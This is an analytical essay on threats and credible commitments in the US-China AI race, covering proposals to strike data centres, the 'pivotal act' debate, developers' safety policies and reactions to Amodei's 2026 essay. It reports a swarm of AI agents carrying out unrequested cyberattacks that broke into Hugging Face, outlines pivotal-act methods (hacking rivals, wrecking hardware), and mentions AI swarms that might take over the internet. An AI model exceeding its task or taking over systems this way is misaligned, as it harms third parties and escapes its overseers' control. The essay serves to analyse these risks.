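Yudkowsky's proposal is closer to a threat than Stokes's. He names both the condition, building a large cluster in defiance of the ban, and the harm that would follow. He also implies an assurance that a country that kept to the limits would be safe. Stokes does not say in the summary what China could do to avoid an intervention, and a Chinese official reading it could not tell which AI research the United States would tolerate.

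But a foreign government had less reason to see Yudkowsky's article as a hint of American policy. He had never held a government post, and his plan would have required the US government to close its own companies' largest data centres, which it showed no sign of wanting to do. Stokes wrote for officials in Washington, named China, and recommended something the Pentagon could do in a meeting. Foreign readers seem to judge a speaker's authority largely by how easily the speaker's government could adopt the idea, and by that test Stokes's recommendation is more worrying, even though it is more modest.

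### What the public would support

A proposal from outside government to strike an AI data centre is more likely to become policy if voters like it, so American public support for such a strike matters to a rival. Polls about other targets are a rough guide to that support. Few Americans in the poll that Nomikos cites would support attacking Iran first, and most of the Israelis who favoured a strike on Iran in 2012 wanted American support for it. Both results suggest that people are reluctant to have their country strike first, particularly alone.

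Attitudes to AI could raise or lower support for an attack. People who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone might support an attack they would otherwise reject, while those who think of a data centre as an office building full of computers might find the idea of attacking one absurd. China, unlike Iran, could also retaliate with nuclear weapons.

A useful survey would have to separate these possibilities. Researchers could tell some respondents that a treaty authorised the strike and others that the United States would act alone, and vary whether the target country had nuclear weapons and how certain the intelligence was. They should also state the risk of war. If they asked only whether the United States should "stop China from building dangerous AI", more respondents would probably agree, but many of them might be thinking of sanctions.

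### Whether to publish such proposals

The first argument for publishing is that it helps advisers prepare. If an American president learned that China was close to AGI, advisers might have only days to recommend what to do. Stokes wants them to work out beforehand what they would need to know. In a rehearsal, they might learn that they could not identify the right buildings, or that China would rebuild within a year, which could make a reckless attack less likely.

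Publication also lets people object before an idea becomes policy. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said that attacking Chinese data centres because of how China might one day use them would be extremely reckless and risk war between two nuclear powers. Guancha's headline, which begins "utterly reckless", echoes his criticism. If Stokes had given his advice only in a classified briefing, Hartung could not have answered it, and Chinese readers would not have learned that some Americans opposed it.

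Readers can value a proposal's frankness even when they doubt the rest of its argument. In a discussion under *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online post about MAIM, one reader praised the proposal for openly including missile attacks on data centres, which many people had left unsaid. But the same reader objected that the proposal presented as inevitable what its authors also wanted to happen, and thought it read too much like an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is a fair criticism of any writer who tells governments that their rivals are bound to attack, because officials who believe it may prepare to attack first.

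Opponents of publication can cite the September reaction to Stokes's report, which Hu used to demand more warheads and Global Times used to accuse the mainstream American media of feeding "war fever" by staying silent. A public threat can provoke a rival without deterring it, and so can a private proposal that the rival mistakes for one. Such a proposal is also unlikely to deter anybody, because its writer can't promise that an attack will follow or that compliance will prevent it. The Chinese government would therefore fear an attack without learning how to avoid one.

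The report also appeared just before the AI talks that Stokes himself favoured. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a newsletter of 2 September, listed an earlier article in which he and a colleague, Daniel Remler, urged Trump to discuss military AI with Xi. Global Times left this out. A Chinese official arguing for the talks would have found the headlines about bombing harder to explain to colleagues than the recommendation to set up diplomatic channels.

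How much harm this did is unclear. Chinese intelligence agencies surely assume that the Pentagon plans for many kinds of war, so they may have learned little from a think-tank report. The commentary was angry, but Hu already wanted more warheads, and Guancha already saw CNAS as hawkish. To show that the report changed Chinese policy, a historian would need internal documents in which officials cited it as a reason to protect data centres or build more missiles.

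Publishing has much of its benefit even if some details are withheld. The public can usefully debate whether the United States should ever attack a rival's AI projects, and under what conditions. It gains much less from knowing which intelligence would justify an attack or which buildings would be hit, and officials can work through those questions in private exercises. Secrecy has its own risk, because a leaked exercise would look more like an official plan than Stokes's report did.

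Authors could also make their proposals harder to misread. Stokes could have made his harder for headline writers to misread by including the strikes in his summary, along with his warning about how dangerous they would be. He could also have said there which Chinese research he thought the United States should leave alone. A hostile newspaper could still have quoted the strikes without the warning, but anyone who looked up the summary would have found the warning.

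## What AI developers say they would do about rivals

Stokes could only recommend interfering with China's AI projects, but a company that builds AI has the skills to attempt it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published promises and warnings about competitors, but the best-known of these contain no threat to sabotage anyone. Breaking into a competitor's computers is a crime, and a public threat to do it would give prosecutors evidence. A company planning sabotage would therefore keep quiet, so the lack of threats is weak evidence of good intentions.

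Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that had nothing to do with their task. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in what became known as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Amodei adds that Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. A developer that promises to leave its rivals alone must therefore also convince them that it controls its own systems.

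### Pivotal acts

The idea closest to a threat of sabotage comes from researchers who worry about AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a 2022 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, defines a pivotal act as a single, large act that puts humanity on a different path. In the version that people argue about most, the first developer to build a powerful enough AI uses it to stop everyone else from building one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips that train AI. He says he does not recommend this and uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would require.

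Critch had argued against planning such an act in an earlier post that year, *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He listed several ways a developer could shut down competitors by force, including hacking into their computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, and flooding the media with campaigns against them. The developer could also demonstrate one of these powers and order competitors to stop or face consequences, which would be a compellent threat from a private company.

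Critch thought the intention would do harm long before the company could act on it. Other institutions would distrust the company and refuse to work with it. It would have to hire people comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and as the company grew, they would begin to distrust one another. If the company built a powerful system, staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves or shut the company down.

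Competitors who knew about the plan would have reason to hurry too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six months of safety tests would save a developer 25 on average by preventing accidents, but would raise its chance of finishing behind a rival from 50% to 80%. If finishing second costs 40 in lost sales, the delay costs 12 on average, so the tests are worth doing. But if the rival plans to shut down everyone else, finishing second might cost 100. The delay then costs 30 on average, more than the tests save, so the developer skips them. Being careful would not protect it, because the rival plans to stop every other project, however careful.

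The company could try to keep its plan secret, but the people working on it would have to know, and AI researchers often move between companies.

Yudkowsky made the opposing case in *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. He argued that even if one developer builds powerful AI safely, a less careful one will soon build it too, and that could kill everyone. He therefore thinks somebody has to prevent the second project, and that any uncontroversial act would be too weak to do so. Critch agreed that humanity may need to change course but wanted many people and institutions to share the work. He thought this would be harder to coordinate but might be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking.

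Their disagreement depends partly on how much time would pass between the first safe system and the first dangerous one. Governments could hardly negotiate a treaty or take control of the world's chips in a few weeks, but they might in several years, and then a company that acted alone would have started a conflict needlessly. Nobody has built a system that could carry out a pivotal act, so neither prediction has been tested directly. Critch's concern about distrust is relevant sooner, because rivals who hear that a company must build superintelligence first can suspect it of planning a pivotal act, even if it has never mentioned one.

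### What the safety policies say about competitors

Developers' published safety policies also show rivals how those developers might behave. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the company "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still called the *Preparedness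 Framework* the foundation of the company's approach.

A competitor could read the clause as a threat that OpenAI will loosen its own rules if the competitor releases something dangerous. But the threat is weak, because a company willing to take that risk probably wouldn't mind if OpenAI took it too, and most of the harm would fall on the public. A regulator may read the clause more as a warning to restrain the careless company before others follow. OpenAI controls its own safeguards, though, so part of what it warns about would be its own choice.

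OpenAI could also use the clause as an excuse. In experiments by Levy and colleagues, people forgave a president who abandoned a threat because of new information, and OpenAI could cite a competitor's release as its new information. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Those reports make the suspicion of an excuse reasonable, but they do not show why OpenAI wrote the clause.

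The conditions limit how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards. If its safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a competitor released a system rated 5, OpenAI could go down to 6 but not to 5. If the competitor then fell to 3, OpenAI could go down to 4, so the limit depends on the least careful company. OpenAI would also do most of the judging itself, and outsiders could easily check only whether it had announced the change.

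Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rival that is close behind could take this as a threat that Anthropic will keep going whether or not its safeguards are ready, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. A regulator could take it as a warning that a company would lose too much by stopping alone. The condition could also serve as an excuse not to pause, because Anthropic has to estimate its own lead and could underestimate it when a pause would be expensive.

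One argument for the weaker promise is that competitors may never have believed Anthropic would pause while they overtook it, and a company has less reason to break a promise that lets it keep going in that case. But under the new rule, rivals can make a pause more likely only by falling behind, which they will not do for that reason.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offers rivals almost the opposite of a threat. It says it will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A careful developer that believed this could finish its safety tests without worrying that OpenAI would overtake it.

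It is unclear whether OpenAI still intends to keep this promise. The charter was on its website in June 2026, and *November update*, by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed OpenAI's restructuring, appears to list the promise as having survived it. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out. According to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new document implies that the company will put staying competitive first if it has to.

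The promise was always hard to enforce, because OpenAI decides which projects are careful enough and how close they are to AGI. Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September 2026 that Anthropic was winning the AI race, yet OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI would not have broken the charter by competing if it thought Anthropic was too careless to qualify or unlikely to succeed within two years. A Chinese developer would have even less reason to rely on the promise, since it could not know whether an American company would consider it "value-aligned".

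### What makes a company's word believable

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied the theory of costly signals to AI in a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In their account, a pledge is credible if whoever makes it stands to lose something by breaking it. By that test, OpenAI's charter promise is weak, because the company could probably drop it by editing a web page and enduring some criticism.

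One of their examples caused trouble for OpenAI, where Helen Toner was then a board member. They contrasted the release of ChatGPT, which had seemed to set off hurried launches at other companies, with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, until a competitor had released something similar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper and that any criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight. The press reported the dispute during the boardroom crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, he returned within days, and Toner left the board.

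Waiting was a sunk cost for Anthropic, which gave up early customers and publicity it could not get back. An insincere company would have been less willing to do this, unless its product was not ready anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice. Sacrifices of that last kind are not evidence of what the company would have chosen freely.

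A company can also tie its hands by letting outsiders monitor it. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they can report incidents and check whether it keeps its safety promises. The evaluators had started work by November. A company that planned to break its promises would be less likely to grant such access, provided the evaluators are free to publish what they find. But giving more people access also creates more chances for someone to steal a model, an example of the tension between transparency and security that CSET's *Decoding Intentions* describes.

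### Who could punish a company

Audience-cost theory assumes that leaders fear people at home who dislike broken promises. A company answers to different people, some of whom would prefer it to break a promise.

| Audience | What it can do if the company breaks a promise | Nearest equivalent for a state |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Resign, speak publicly, or join a competitor | Officials and generals, who can rarely join a rival government |
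| Investors | Sell their shares or sue, though they may welcome the change | Legislators who control the budget |
| Regulators | Impose fines, or turn the promise into law | None with similar power over a sovereign state |
| Foreign governments | Restrict its products, or blame its home country | Rival governments |

Skilled staff are hard to replace and can leave immediately, while voters must wait for an election. The researcher Jacob Coxon attracted attention far beyond the industry when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly about the speed of AI development. Amodei also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Thezvi suspects some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

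Investors may push the other way. A company that promises to slow down and then speeds up may see its value rise. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. After the sale, investors could sue if the company had misled them about its plans, so a promise in its share prospectus would be more costly to break than one in an essay. But prospectuses usually warn that plans may change.

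Foreign governments have the hardest task, because they must also decide whether the company speaks for its country. CSET notes that a company's motives may differ from those of its home state. Imbrie and colleagues add that a commitment is more credible when public and private leaders send matching messages. When Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, he and the American government were sending conflicting messages.

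### Amodei's essay of September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, giving two reasons to slow AI development. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that its progress would outpace people's ability to control it. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not ask for a halt to training.

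His plan had three steps. First, Anthropic adopted the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law can bar such agreements between rivals. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

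Amodei also asked the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect its AI models from theft, and crack down on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that these measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years.

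The two halves are compatible, because a company that will not pause without a large lead, as Semafor reported of Anthropic, can slow down more easily if its competitors do too. Reuters' *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that Amodei, in an interview with CBS News, called the chance that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. But the need for a large lead means that China would have to accept a larger American lead before the Americans felt safe enough to be careful.

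### How Americans answered

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and said OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Their support was easy to give, since agreeing with an essay did not require any of them to slow down. Altman's pledge on evaluators would be a greater burden on OpenAI, and outsiders could see whether the company kept it.

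Trump rejected the idea, calling efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Limits that needed government help were therefore unlikely to come soon, and a Chinese official had no reason to treat the essay as an American offer.

Other critics questioned Amodei's motives or his standing. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentioned a theory that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's share sale, though he chose to take the essay at face value. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, mocked him as an aspiring diplomat who had told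 CBS he held "a hawkish position on China".

### How China read it

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay at a press conference on Monday, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global efforts to govern AI. He was answering a journalist's question, so his response does not show that Beijing regarded the essay as American policy.

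The commerce ministry's reaction is harder to interpret. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", and that it treated a personal blog post like White House policy. An NPR report carried by WYSO describes the ministry rejecting a recent accusation by American security agencies that Chinese developers had engaged in "malicious" distillation. The ministry may have been responding to both the essay and the accusation. A company and its government had made similar complaints within a week, so Chinese readers could easily take them for one campaign.

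State media were blunter. Global Times' *Targeting China's AI* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" with a hidden agenda of containing China, citing the chip ban, the crackdown on distillation and tighter security as evidence. The charge is partly fair, since Amodei did want to slow China down. But he said so openly, and his third step fits badly with the newspaper's claim that he wanted to exclude China from governing AI.

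Chinese experts made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms policy commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with free Chinese models, so it would profit from restrictions on them. Liu Shaoshan, a director of robotics and AI research in Shenzhen, thought that a company that describes its technology as decisive for national security is no longer an ordinary company but "strategic infrastructure". A company that makes this claim to impress Washington may therefore become a more tempting target for a foreign government.

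China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published his own warning the day after Amodei's essay. He cited the technology of Anthropic and OpenAI and wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. He may have written this before he saw the essay, but it still suggests that Chinese officials worry about what American developers can do, even though they have not threatened to do it.

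Some Chinese engineers distrust the companies too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a 13 September post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to match his own programming skill within a year, but saw no point in holding back because other companies would carry on. He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This resembles the distrust and haste that Critch predicted, but Liu gives competition in general as his reason for racing and does not say that he fears sabotage.

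Amodei's choice of words may also have made cooperation harder. In a letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser objected to labels such as "authoritarian" and "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people more opposed to cooperating against a shared threat, but acknowledged that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would negotiate.

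### A restriction with no way out

In the essay, Amodei was recommending a policy to his own government, not threatening China. Like a threat, the essay promised harm to a rival, but it gave China no way to avoid that harm. In his November follow-up, Amodei welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, but he still wanted the United States to keep its export controls while pursuing cooperation. He added that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official could conclude that the restrictions would stay even if China slowed down. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also limited China's access to computing power.

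The column in the New Indian Express makes a similar objection using a mathematical model of a race between two countries. In one of the model's four situations, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the column, this situation ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not end it. If so, Amodei should have written less about chips and more about sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing, which the column says he covered in one sentence. But a shortage of chips would also slow the country behind, giving the leader more time for safety work.

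In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Salib proposed using the restrictions to bargain. He argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently second, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI to get a deal that binds both countries. China would then have a reason to comply, if it believed that the Americans would also slow down and would stop the throttling. Only the US government could make this offer, because it decides which chips American companies may export.
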